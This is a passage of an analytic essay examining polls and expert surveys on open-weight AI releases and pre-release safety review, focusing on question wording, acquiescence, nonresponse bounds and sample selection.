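| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Required or voluntary review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review before release, for or against | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| A formal review process or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
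| A bill requiring safety tests before release, for or against | 71% | 13% | 16% |

The row on government-led or company-led standards is closest to the Demand Progress question, but support for the stricter option was 24 points lower than in that poll. Although the polls were seven months apart, their wording could explain the gap without a change in opinion. Demand Progress did not say who would set or check its "national" standards and gave no arguments against them. The institute wrote that the federal government would set the standards and evaluate companies, and it described company leaders as the people who understand the technology best. Voters still preferred the stricter option by at least 36 points in every row. About a fifth chose the voluntary approach that the president had just adopted.

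Among Democrats, 70% preferred required review, compared with 62% of Republicans. With about 350 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size. Support for the bill requiring tests was 72% in both parties.

The AI Policy Institute had asked about the same bill earlier in the year. In its *Generic Toplines* (2026), a poll of 2,830 likely voters on 17 to 21 January, 76% supported the bill and 10% opposed it. That sample came from battleground House districts (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026), while the June sample was national. Because the populations differ and the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, the drop from 76% to 71% is not good evidence that support declined.

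Pollsters that are not advocacy groups have found similar results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports in its title that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The university's Brian O'Neill said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a panel recruited by random sampling, unlike most of the polls above. Of the 1,320 adults who answered in June and July 2026, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Neither poll shows how many people want a check before release, but they make it unlikely that the support found by advocacy groups came from favourable wording alone.

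### Why support for review is larger, and why it doesn't settle open weights

The fairest comparison between public views on open-sourcing and on review before release comes from 2023, when the AI Policy Institute asked about both within about six weeks, using YouGov each time. The first poll surveyed 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July, with a margin of error of 3.3 points (AI Policy Institute, 2023). AI Impacts records that 65% supported requiring any advanced model to "demonstrate safety" before release, and 11% opposed it. In the September poll, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. Respondents in both polls had read brief arguments. Support for requiring proof of safety was 18 points higher than opposition to open-sourcing, and the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points.

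If the two samples represented the same voters with the same opinions, between 12% and 47% of voters both opposed open-sourcing and wanted proof of safety. At the upper limit, every opponent of open-sourcing also wanted that proof, and another 18% of voters wanted it without opposing open-sourcing. That 18% is more than a quarter of the safety rule's supporters. At the lower limit (65 + 47 − 100), most supporters of the rule did not oppose open-sourcing. The published figures don't allow a narrower estimate, since YouGov did not ask the same people both questions.

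Voters who want models reviewed before release might still accept open weights for models that pass, if they trust the reviewer. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 voters about a system of safety mandates under which a company could release a model only after a government board had certified that the company had dealt with extreme risks. Of the respondents, 73% preferred this system to no regulation, which got 7%, and 58% preferred it to a ban on building larger models, which got 20%. The question did not limit the form of release, so a developer could have published the weights of a certified model.

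The board would need to apply a stricter test in that case, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. But voters can prefer certification to no certification without knowing this, and the question gave them no reason to think about it.

The polls also cover many releases that don't involve open weights. Pollsters count a new version of a company's online chatbot as a release, and most voters know AI through such chatbots. Someone who says the government should test models before release may be thinking of an app on their phone, so their answer may not reflect any view on open weights.

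The polls also offered a limited choice of answers. Demand Progress asked respondents to choose between required standards and letting developers decide for themselves, so anyone who distrusted the developers had an obvious answer. But distrust of large companies is also one of the main reasons for supporting open weights. A voter who thinks a few technology firms have too much power over AI policy, as 78% of the Demand Progress sample did, could reasonably want both strict safety standards and freely downloadable models. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll had the same limitation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents the results as a preference for mandatory standards over every alternative, but the alternatives were options such as no regulation or a ban on building more powerful systems. Respondents could not choose to open the weights of a model that had passed its tests.

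A person could also oppose both open-sourcing and review. The owner of a software company might think that firms should keep their models private, as they do their source code, and that the government should not inspect them. The 7% who chose "company discretion" in one poll and the 47% who chose "don't open-source" in another may overlap without either group containing the other.

Some polls that seem closer to the subject are actually about theft. In July 2023 Ipsos asked 1,000 Americans about the promises that AI companies had made to the White House. Ipsos is the only pollster listed by AI Impacts that has used the word "weights" in a public poll, and it described them as "the most important part of an AI system". By 72% to 16%, respondents supported companies investing in security to protect them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found 70% in favour and 14% against requiring strong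 cybersecurity at AI companies to keep foreign governments from getting their technology. Protecting weights from theft makes sense only for companies that keep them private, but people can support it without thinking that every company should do so.

Support for review is therefore weak evidence about open weights, but other answers in the June 2026 poll are harder to reconcile with open release. The institute asked whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 86% agreed while 6% disagreed. Nobody can guarantee an off switch for a model that thousands of people have copied. If voters meant this literally, opposition to open-sourcing the most powerful systems should be nearly twice the 47% found in 2023. Voters may have become more cautious since then, but more likely, most of them pictured a single machine or a company's data centre and never considered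 a model with copies all over the world. An advocate of closed weights could fairly ask them to consider those copies. An advocate of open weights could answer that people easily agree to an off switch when nobody mentions what they would have to give up for it, and that 30% took neither side on the 2023 question, which at least included arguments.

The 2023 poll can't be compared with the expert survey of the same year either, although 84.3% of the experts and 47% of the voters gave the cautious answer. The experts judged a rule with an exception for models that the company could show to be safe, while the voters chose between open-sourcing powerful models and not doing so. A voter who would accept open release after a successful safety test may have ended up among the 47% against, the 23% in favour or the 30% who chose neither. If the institute had added the exception, some opponents might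 have been less opposed to open-sourcing, and some supporters might have agreed that a company should have to prove its model safe first.

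## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The table collects the main questions from the surveys described so far. Quotation marks enclose the survey-writers' own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Who answered | Wording | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conference authors, 2019 | How strong a duty researchers have to share a trained model, from none to sharing it every time | 22% chose every time |
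| The same authors | "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review" | 59% agreed |
| AI safety and governance experts, 2023 | AGI labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they can show that a release is "sufficiently safe" | 84.3% agreed |
| US voters, July 2023 | Whether to make any advanced model "demonstrate safety" before release | 65% for, 11% against |
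| US voters, September 2023 | Whether "we should open source powerful AI models" | 23% for, 47% against |
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 | "Advanced AI models should be open-source" | Most agreed |
| Users of YouCongress and public figures it quotes, 2025 | Whether to ban any future open-source model that "can be used to create weapons of mass destruction" | Split |
| Likely US voters, 2025 | Whether companies must meet "minimum national safety standards" or may "determine for themselves" | 86% for standards, 7% for company choice |

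The 2023 experts and 2024 authors appear to disagree, but because of the word "unless", one person could have agreed with both statements. For example, someone might want advanced models to be open and also want labs to test them first.

### The "unless" clause

Statement 37, the one on open-sourcing in the 2023 expert survey, could have been looser or stricter. Here are three other versions.

- **Danger rule (looser):** labs should not open-source a powerful model if there is good evidence that doing so would be dangerous.
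- **Audit rule (stricter):** labs should not open-source a powerful model unless outside auditors have found it safe even with its refusals trained away.
- **Flat ban (strictest):** labs should not open-source powerful models.

Four invented respondents might answer as follows.

| Respondent | Danger rule | Statement 37 | Audit rule | Flat ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi thinks critics should have to prove that a release is harmful | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
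| Marta accepts a lab's own two-week test as proof of safety | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Kofi wants outsiders to attack the model before release | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Lena thinks no test can rule out a disaster | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

Support falls from all four respondents to one, although nobody has changed their mind. Statement 37 also separates Ravi from Marta, even though both would allow most releases, and groups Marta with Lena, even though they would disagree about nearly every model that a lab proposed to publish.

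The survey can't show how many of its 43 supporters resembled Marta. If 20 of them did, the audit rule would have won 23 of the 51 votes, or 45%. Real respondents' views would also be less clear-cut than those of these four. Lena might reject the danger rule as too weak, and an agreement scale would group her with people who find it too strict.

The statement was originally titled "No open-sourcing". In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the charts and discussion "to avoid misconceptions", and kept the old title only in the full list of statements. They don't say, in the paper or in the summary published by GovAI, whether respondents saw the titles. They do say that they left the paper's eight subject categories out of the questionnaire, but they don't say the same about the titles. This faintly suggests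 that respondents saw the titles, but the titles may have been only chart labels.

If respondents did see the title "No open-sourcing", some may have hurriedly read the statement as a flat ban and rejected it, which would mean that support for the actual rule was above 84.3%. Others may have agreed with the title without weighing the exception, so some of the agreement may have been with a stricter rule.

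The new title is too close to the danger rule. It forbids unsafe releases, while the statement forbids any release that nobody has shown to be safe, including the release of an untested model. Anyone who sees only the chart label will wonder why seven experts favoured unsafe open-sourcing, when they may only have objected to the burden of proof.

### Undefined words and missing dates

The 2023 respondents had to decide for themselves what "powerful", "sufficiently safe" and "open-source" meant. None of them answered "I don't know" to statement 37, even though these terms are vague.

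Unfamiliar terms produced many "I don't know" answers. Thirteen of the 51 respondents (25.5%) chose "I don't know" when a statement recommended "enterprise risk management" and gave two technical frameworks as examples. Seven did so for a statement that named two information security standards. Schuett and colleagues think the examples were too specific. People notice when they don't recognise an acronym, but each reader supplies a meaning for everyday words like "powerful" and "safe" without noticing that they are vague. The lack of "I don't know" answers to statement 37 shows that the experts found it easy to read, but they may still have interpreted it differently.

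Even journalists use "open-source" vaguely. Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, analysed 223 articles from American, French and Chinese newspapers and found inaccurate terminology, misleading information and a tendency to treat models as either open or closed. The releases they describe differ in what was published and how it may be used. The developers of OLMo published its training data, code and weights. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but not the training data or code.

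These differences matter little for statement 37, because people get the weights in all three cases, and the worry about misuse comes mainly from that. They matter more for the 2024 statement, since an academic who wants to inspect training data would be satisfied with OLMo but not with Llama 2.

Statement 37 also sets no time limit, which can affect people's answers. A 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 9% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. An earlier YouGov question without a time limit found 44% calling extinction very or somewhat likely, but its answer options were different, so the missing time limit can't explain the whole gap between the two polls. The experts who answered statement 37 may have had equally different periods in mind.

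### The tendency to agree

People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and they measure it by giving one group a statement and a comparable group its opposite. In a well-known example from *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981), about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of the other group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Nobody can consistently believe both, so the two figures should total no more than 100%, but they total about 117%.

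Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed a number of experiments on people's tendency to agree with survey statements and put the average effect at about 10 percentage points. Some people agree to be polite. Others think first of reasons why a statement might be true and stop there. The effect is usually stronger among people with less schooling, so governance specialists may be less prone to it than the public. But specialists who spend 15 seconds on each statement can also stop at the first good reason to agree.

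All 50 statements in the 2023 survey recommended more caution, more openness to scrutiny or better management. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement would therefore have raised all 50 results. If statement 37 was inflated by the average 10 points, the true figure was about 74%, which is still a large majority. Comparisons between the statements are therefore safer than the percentages themselves.

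Comparisons between surveys are less reliable. The 2024 statement favoured openness rather than caution, so the tendency to agree with statements would have increased support for caution in 2023 and for openness in 2024. If the effect was average-sized in both surveys, the two groups would look 20 points further apart than they were.

Statement 37 and the statement against deploying models far more capable than existing ones were the only two of the 50 worded as things labs "should not" do, and both were among the four with the most disagreement. To defend open release, a respondent had to disagree with a prohibition that contained an exception, so it would be easy to tick the wrong end of the scale in a hurry. Another possibility is that prohibitions are less popular than recommendations of good practice.

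The researchers could have tested for acquiescence by giving half the respondents a reversed statement, such as "AGI labs should be free to open-source powerful models unless there is strong evidence of danger". But with 51 people, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about 20 points, too wide to detect a 10-point effect. The 2024 survey had 4,260 usable responses, and splitting them would have given a margin of about 3 points. No known survey on open models has split its respondents this way.

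### Opinions made up on the spot

People can answer a question about a subject they have never thought about, and survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented, and about a third offered an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

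Most voters had little chance to hear about open weights before the AI Policy Institute ran its poll on open-sourcing in September 2023. Paris and colleagues searched for articles going back to January 2020, and only 16 of the 223 they analysed had appeared before June 2023. Nearly a third of the voters polled reasonably took neither side. Many of the others were probably reacting to the brief arguments they had just read, or to the word "powerful".

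People build pseudo-opinions from whatever the question provides, so describing the same subject differently can change their answers a lot. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as computers that can "think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase and with more answer options, and estimated the figure at 48%. The Monmouth wording may have made people think of hostile robots.

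Other answers from that year were inconsistent. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that 6%, 10% or 22% of Americans thought AI was already smarter than humans, depending on the survey. People also expected human-level AI in about five years, but most didn't expect AI to automate their own jobs soon. Someone with a settled view of how fast AI was progressing would have had trouble giving both answers.

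### Adding a counter-argument

One remedy is to give people both sides of the argument, but two polls on pausing AI research show how hard it is to measure the effect. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

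Rethink Priorities thought that YouGov's wording might steer people towards supporting a pause. Its own poll of 2,444 adults later that month mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. YouGov had found 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed across three versions of its question. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the gap.

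But one of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of the opposing view, and it found 60% in support and 21% opposed, much like the others. The counter-argument therefore seems to have made little difference within YouGov's polls. The lower figure from Rethink Priorities could come from its wording, a middle option that a fifth of people chose, its different pool of respondents or the weeks between the polls. Different polls can also get different results from nearly identical questions. Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency regulating AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and Rethink Priorities found 70%.

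Results also depend on how a poll handles undecided people. AI Impacts lists another YouGov poll on a six-month pause, with 80% in support and 19% opposed. Almost nobody is undecided in those figures, so YouGov probably offered no "not sure" option or left those answers out. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 81% in this one, which narrows the gap between the two from 29 points to 14.

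The lead for a pause was 39 points in the YouGov version with an opposing view and 26 in the Rethink Priorities poll. A 13-point drop like that would not have reversed the 2023 result on open-sourcing, where opponents led by 24 points. They would still have led by 11, and the voters in that poll had already read brief arguments. Describing open-source AI differently might have changed the result more. I would expect a question that mentioned hospitals running a model on their own computers, or criminals doing so, to change answers more than any counter-argument has.

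### Asking about research tools

The same people may also think differently about open models when a question is about using the models themselves. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Research Tools*, surveyed 816 published researchers, 40% of them computer scientists, about using language models in their work. When asked whether their view of the benefits and risks would depend on the model coming from "an open-source or non-profit entity versus a commercial corporation", 55% of the 655 who answered said yes.

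Liao and colleagues also invited respondents to explain their answers. Of the 386 explanations they classified, 59% favoured open-source or non-profit models, 3% favoured commercial ones and 38% expressed no preference. They conclude that researchers overall prefer open-source or non-profit models, but that 59% is 228 people, or 28% of the full sample. People with a preference may have been more willing to write an explanation.

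The most common reasons were the developer's incentives, transparency and ethics. Respondents feared that companies would manipulate a model's output for profit, and thought they could trust a model more if outsiders could examine it. Some raised reproducibility, though Liao and colleagues don't report how many. If a company changes or withdraws a model that it runs on its own servers, other scientists can't repeat an experiment that used it unless they have a copy of the weights. One respondent thought research was reproducible only with open-source models.

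The question combined a model's openness with the type of organisation behind it, although the two are separate. Meta is a commercial corporation that has published weights, and a non-profit can keep its models private. Some respondents used "open-source" and "non-profit" as if they meant the same, so the researchers had to count the two terms together. Among those who noticed the problem, one pointed out that a non-profit like OpenAI can easily become commercial. Another doubted that any language model was really open-source, since even companies that share weights reveal little about the training data.

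Respondents also understood "risk" differently here. When they described the risks of language models in research, they wrote about invented facts, plagiarism and fabricated data. The question did not prompt them to consider someone else using the same model to attack a bank. A chemist could tell Liao and colleagues that she trusts open models more and also agree with statement 37 without contradicting herself, because reproducible work requires a good model that stays available, not necessarily the most powerful one.

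### "A feature, not a bug"

The abstract wording in Schuett and colleagues' survey probably encouraged high agreement, which they call "a feature, not a bug". They argue that a first survey should find the practices that almost everyone supports, and that later work can settle the details.

That is a reasonable defence of most of the list, but not of statement 37. Two experts who agree that labs should assess risks before deployment may want different amounts of testing, but they are asking for the same kind of thing and could compromise. Marta and Lena both agree with statement 37, but if a lab asked them about a particular model, Marta would tell it to go ahead and Lena would tell it to stop, so settling the details would reopen the whole dispute.

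Some of the experts' other comments suggest that this was a real problem. Participants in the workshop held during the survey said the main obstacles to best practices included a lack of agreed definitions and of criteria for evaluating models. A lab would need both to show that a release was "sufficiently safe". In the questionnaire's open comments, two respondents who could both have agreed with statement 37 made different proposals. One proposed special licences and intermediate degrees of openness, and the other proposed that labs limit even API access to approved and vetted applications.

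The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two experts assess the paper, and both rated it highly (Pacchiardi and Reinstein 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). However, in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, one evaluator objected that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" and don't make respondents face trade-offs. The evaluator asked whether respondents would still support outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. Statement 37 involves similar trade-offs, since proving that a model is safe might take a year and might be too expensive for a small developer.

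The reply from Schuett and colleagues does hold for one part of the statement. Despite their other disagreements, 43 of the 51 experts thought that a lab should have to give some evidence of safety before publishing a powerful model's weights, and only a broad question could have shown that so easily. To learn which models the experts would allow to be released, a researcher would have to describe a specific model, including what it can do, which tests the lab ran, the results and how long the wait has been. Given that description, Marta and Lena would have to give different answers.

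## Who was asked and who answered

Whom a survey result represents depends on how researchers found the people they asked and on which of them replied. A clearer version of statement 37 would still have gone to the same 92 people in 2023, and many of the 41 who didn't reply would probably not have replied to that version either.

### Four kinds of sample

| Sample | How people got in | Replies | Whom the answers can describe |
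|---|---|---|---|
| Experts picked by the researchers (2023) | The team judged them to be leading experts | 51 of 92 | The people on the list, and others much like them |
| Authors of research papers (2019) | They had papers at NeurIPS or ICML | 524 of 3,030 | Authors at those conferences, if those who ignored the survey think alike |
| Public figures quoted on a website (2025) | Someone added a quotation from them | No invitations | Nobody beyond the people quoted |
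| Online panels of voters (2023–2026) | They signed up to take surveys | No comparable figure | Voters, if weighting corrects for who signs up |

Researchers who pick their own experts can cover a small field quickly, and their respondents understand the question, but another team would pick different people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. The team began with people at a conference on safe and ethical AI who had done some research, then advertised on social media and searched Google Scholar for authors on neglected topics. This improved the mix of topics, but 91% of the respondents were still in North America or Europe. An open advertisement also makes it impossible to calculate a response rate.

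A list of conference authors follows a rule that anyone can check, so two teams using it would invite the same people. A collection of public statements, such as the YouCongress poll that Björkegren cites, depends instead on which quotations people happen to add.

Voter polls mostly survey people who have joined a polling firm's panel. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) calls such groups non-probability samples. For a probability sample, researchers choose at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses.

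Firms that use panels try to correct for the difference by weighting. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a poll have degrees, but only 40% of voters do. If 40% of graduates and 55% of everyone else oppose open-sourcing, the raw result is 46%. Counting graduates for less and the others for more, to match the electorate, gives 49%. But weighting assumes that voters without degrees who join panels think like those who don't join. That is doubtful for questions about AI, since people who take surveys online probably use more technology than other people.

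### The 41 experts who did not reply

In the 2023 survey, 43 people agreed with statement 37, eight gave another answer and 41 did not reply. Agreement among all 92 people on the list could therefore have been from 47% (43 / 92), if none of the 41 agreed, to 91% (84 / 92), if all of them did.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same reasoning to election polls. For statement 37, the lower limit is the share of respondents who agree multiplied by the response rate, 0.843 × 0.554 = 0.467. The upper limit adds the share who did not respond, 0.467 + 0.446 = 0.913. If a pollster knows nothing about nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint, which minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint for statement 37 is 69%, give or take 22 points.

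The method gives very wide margins of error for ordinary polls. In mid-2024 the New York Times and Siena College interviewed 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The usual calculation gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-candidate vote, give or take 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski, assuming nothing about the people who didn't respond, put his share at 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. When they assume that between 30% and 70% of those people preferred Trump, the margin of error falls to about 20 points.

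Similar assumptions help with statement 37, and the upper end of its range is much more plausible than the lower. For agreement to be as low as 47%, all 41 people who didn't respond would have to reject a statement that only one in seven respondents rejected. The researchers chose all 92 people by the same criteria. The survey covered 50 practices, so opposing one was a poor reason to ignore the whole survey, and most of the 41 were probably busy.

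Agreement among all 92 people asked was probably a little below 84%, because those who thought the exercise too cautious, or who disliked the term "AGI lab", had less reason to answer. If between half and nine-tenths of the 41 who did not answer would have agreed, the figure for all 92 is between 69% and 87%. Only four of the 41 would have had to agree to make a majority of 47.

The larger surveys have much wider ranges. In 2019, 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review, but only 17% of the authors contacted had responded, so support among all those contacted could have been from 10% to 93%. In University College London's 2024 survey, about 4% of the people invited gave usable answers, so the range is 96 points wide. The smallest survey has the narrowest range, but it applies only to the 92 people on that survey's list.

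### Why the margin of error doesn't apply

With 51 respondents and 84.3% agreement, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 10 points, or a range from 74% to 94%. That range is wrong for the 92 people invited. Their agreement could be anywhere from 47% to 91%, depending on the views of the 41 who didn't respond.

The range doesn't describe a wider population of experts either, because the formula assumes a random sample and the 2023 team did not choose people at random. If the team had repeated the exercise, it would have invited and overlooked mostly the same people. Inviting more experts by the same method would shrink the calculated margin, but the sample still wouldn't be random.

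AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) limits margins of sampling error to surveys in which everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The 2023 survey team's sample doesn't qualify, because engineers the team had never heard of could not be selected. Opt-in online polls don't qualify either, though many are published with a margin. Since 2015 AAPOR has allowed pollsters to report precision for opt-in samples, but AAPOR (2016) requires them to give "a detailed description of how the underlying model was specified" and to explain how they validated its assumptions.

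The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 4.2 points, while a random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. Weighting probably explains most of the difference, because a result is less stable when some answers count for much more than others. Based on the reported margin, the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 545 people.

### Whom the 2023 researchers left out

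The 2023 team judged expertise by people's publications and roles at relevant organisations, and also considered whether they were available and willing to take part. The 55.4% response rate was high partly because the team had chosen people who were likely to say yes.

Schuett and colleagues concede that their list was probably biased towards experts they knew. Some of the named respondents had close ties to GovAI, which ran the survey. Robert Trager worked there, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind had been there when he co-wrote the 2019 survey of conference authors.

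They also regret leaving out people early in their careers and people from neighbouring fields, such as safety engineering, organisation studies and the aviation and nuclear industries. Aviation and nuclear engineers would have been particularly useful on statement 37, because their industries have long had to show that something is safe before using it. They might have had firmer views than AI researchers on what "demonstrate" should require, or on whether anyone could show that a language model is safe.

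Developers of open models were thinly represented. Of the 33 named respondents, only Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face worked for a company built around sharing models. Andrew Trask listed OpenMined, which makes open-source privacy software. Nobody listed Meta or a Chinese institution, though Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. Some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked on open models.

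A few more developers of open models could have changed the result noticeably. If the researchers had added 20, and all had replied but only five had agreed, agreement would have been 48 of 71, or 68%. That is still a clear majority, but it would have suggested much more disagreement.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* defends its small sample on the grounds that the 92 were a large number of the leading experts in a relatively small field. This is a fair answer to concerns about size, because when a survey reaches most of a field, few people are left who could change the result. It doesn't address concerns about selection, because the researchers decided who belonged to the field and had no independent count of its members to compare with their list.

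AI safety and governance specialists are a sensible group to ask about risk assessment. But Statement 37 also depends on the benefits of open release, which people who build on open models know more about than most governance researchers do. The survey is good evidence that specialists in AI safety and governance supported the rule in spring 2023, but much weaker evidence about AI experts in general.

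### Who answered in 2019

Because conference authors leave a public record, Zhang and colleagues could compare the people who answered their survey with a random sample of 446 who did not.

| | Responded | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Worked in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Currently a PhD student | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |

The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. The respondents were more junior, had fewer citations, and were more often academics. Some people worked in both academia and industry, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Part of the sample had taken a similar survey in 2016, which may have made them more willing to answer this one.

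These differences probably had little effect on the results. An estimated 70% of the people contacted were academics, compared with 80% of the respondents. Even if academics and everyone else had differed by 20 points on pre-publication review, correcting the mix would have moved the overall result by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of a worrying bias, but their comparison relied on public records of where people work, so it could not detect whether those who answered and those who didn't had different opinions about publishing dangerous research. They also note that their list may underweight product-focused researchers in industry, some of whom help decide whether a company publishes its weights.

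### When the choice of experts decides the result

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

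Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). None was about open weights or releasing models, so the survey can't show what any group thinks of open release. But the results illustrate how much answers about AI risk can depend on who counts as an expert.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
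| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The academics leaned slightly towards thinking the risks overstated, while the safety researchers firmly disagreed. In a combined sample of the two groups, the mean falls below the neutral 3 once safety researchers make up about 16%, and it is 2.42 with equal numbers of each. A researcher could therefore report that experts think the risks overstated, or that they don't, depending on the mix of the two groups. The choice of experts matters less for the last statement, because all three groups agreed with it.

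The safety group's means all match multiples of one-seventh, so it probably had only seven people, most of them from one fellowship. The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain.

Views also varied with knowledge of safety arguments. Field asked respondents how well they knew "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

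Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But it may also be that people who were already worried are the ones who read it. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three about technological dangers and one a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The passages barely changed anyone's views. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but it is weak evidence because respondents read for only a few minutes.

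In 2019, the conference authors who knew more about safety research were more likely to support pre-publication review, so this knowledge probably affects views on release too. Almost all the respondents to statement 37 had a record in AI safety or governance. Ordinary machine-learning researchers might well have agreed with the statement less, but no one has surveyed them on it.

Experts in different professions sometimes give similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. But they were predicting events rather than judging what companies should do, and the institute did not group them by how familiar they were with safety research.

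### A survey that would do better

A better survey would choose participants from lists that another team could reconstruct. One list could cover everyone credited on the technical reports of the most downloaded open-weight models, and another the equivalent staff for leading closed models. The survey team would find machine-learning researchers in conference programmes and governance specialists in journals. It would then invite people at random from each list until each group had filled its quota. The quotas would keep developers of open models from being only one or two of 51 respondents.

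With 200 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 10 percentage points. Getting 200 answers at a 20% response rate would take 1,000 invitations per group. If a group's list has fewer than 1,000 names, the researchers could invite everyone on it. They should also translate the questions into Chinese.

Survey teams would need to publish each group's answers separately. Suppose 85% of governance specialists and 35% of open-model developers agreed with statement 37. Overall agreement would be 60% if the two groups counted equally, and 72.5% if the specialists counted three times as much. Nobody has established how much each group's opinion should count, so neither weighting is correct.

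Researchers could also email a single question to people who ignore the survey. In 2023, each extra answer to statement 37 would have narrowed the range of possible results for everyone on the list by about 1.1 points. Asking only about that statement might have brought in many of the 41 missing answers.

Finally, surveys should ask the same people the same question every year. If agreement fell from 84% to 70% between two different samples, nobody could tell whether experts had changed their minds or different experts had replied. Zhang and colleagues called for studies that follow the same respondents. Statement 37 is vague, but repeating it word for word would allow a comparison with 2023, and a second question about a specific model could add the missing detail.

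The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel launched with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute planned to survey the panel monthly for three years from June 2025, repeating many questions. The industry group includes people from Meta and Nvidia, which publish model weights, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The panel's closest question so far is about government restrictions on releases of both open and closed models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in mid-2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The institute could add statement 37 to a monthly survey at little cost, though it would probably need to recruit more developers of open models first.
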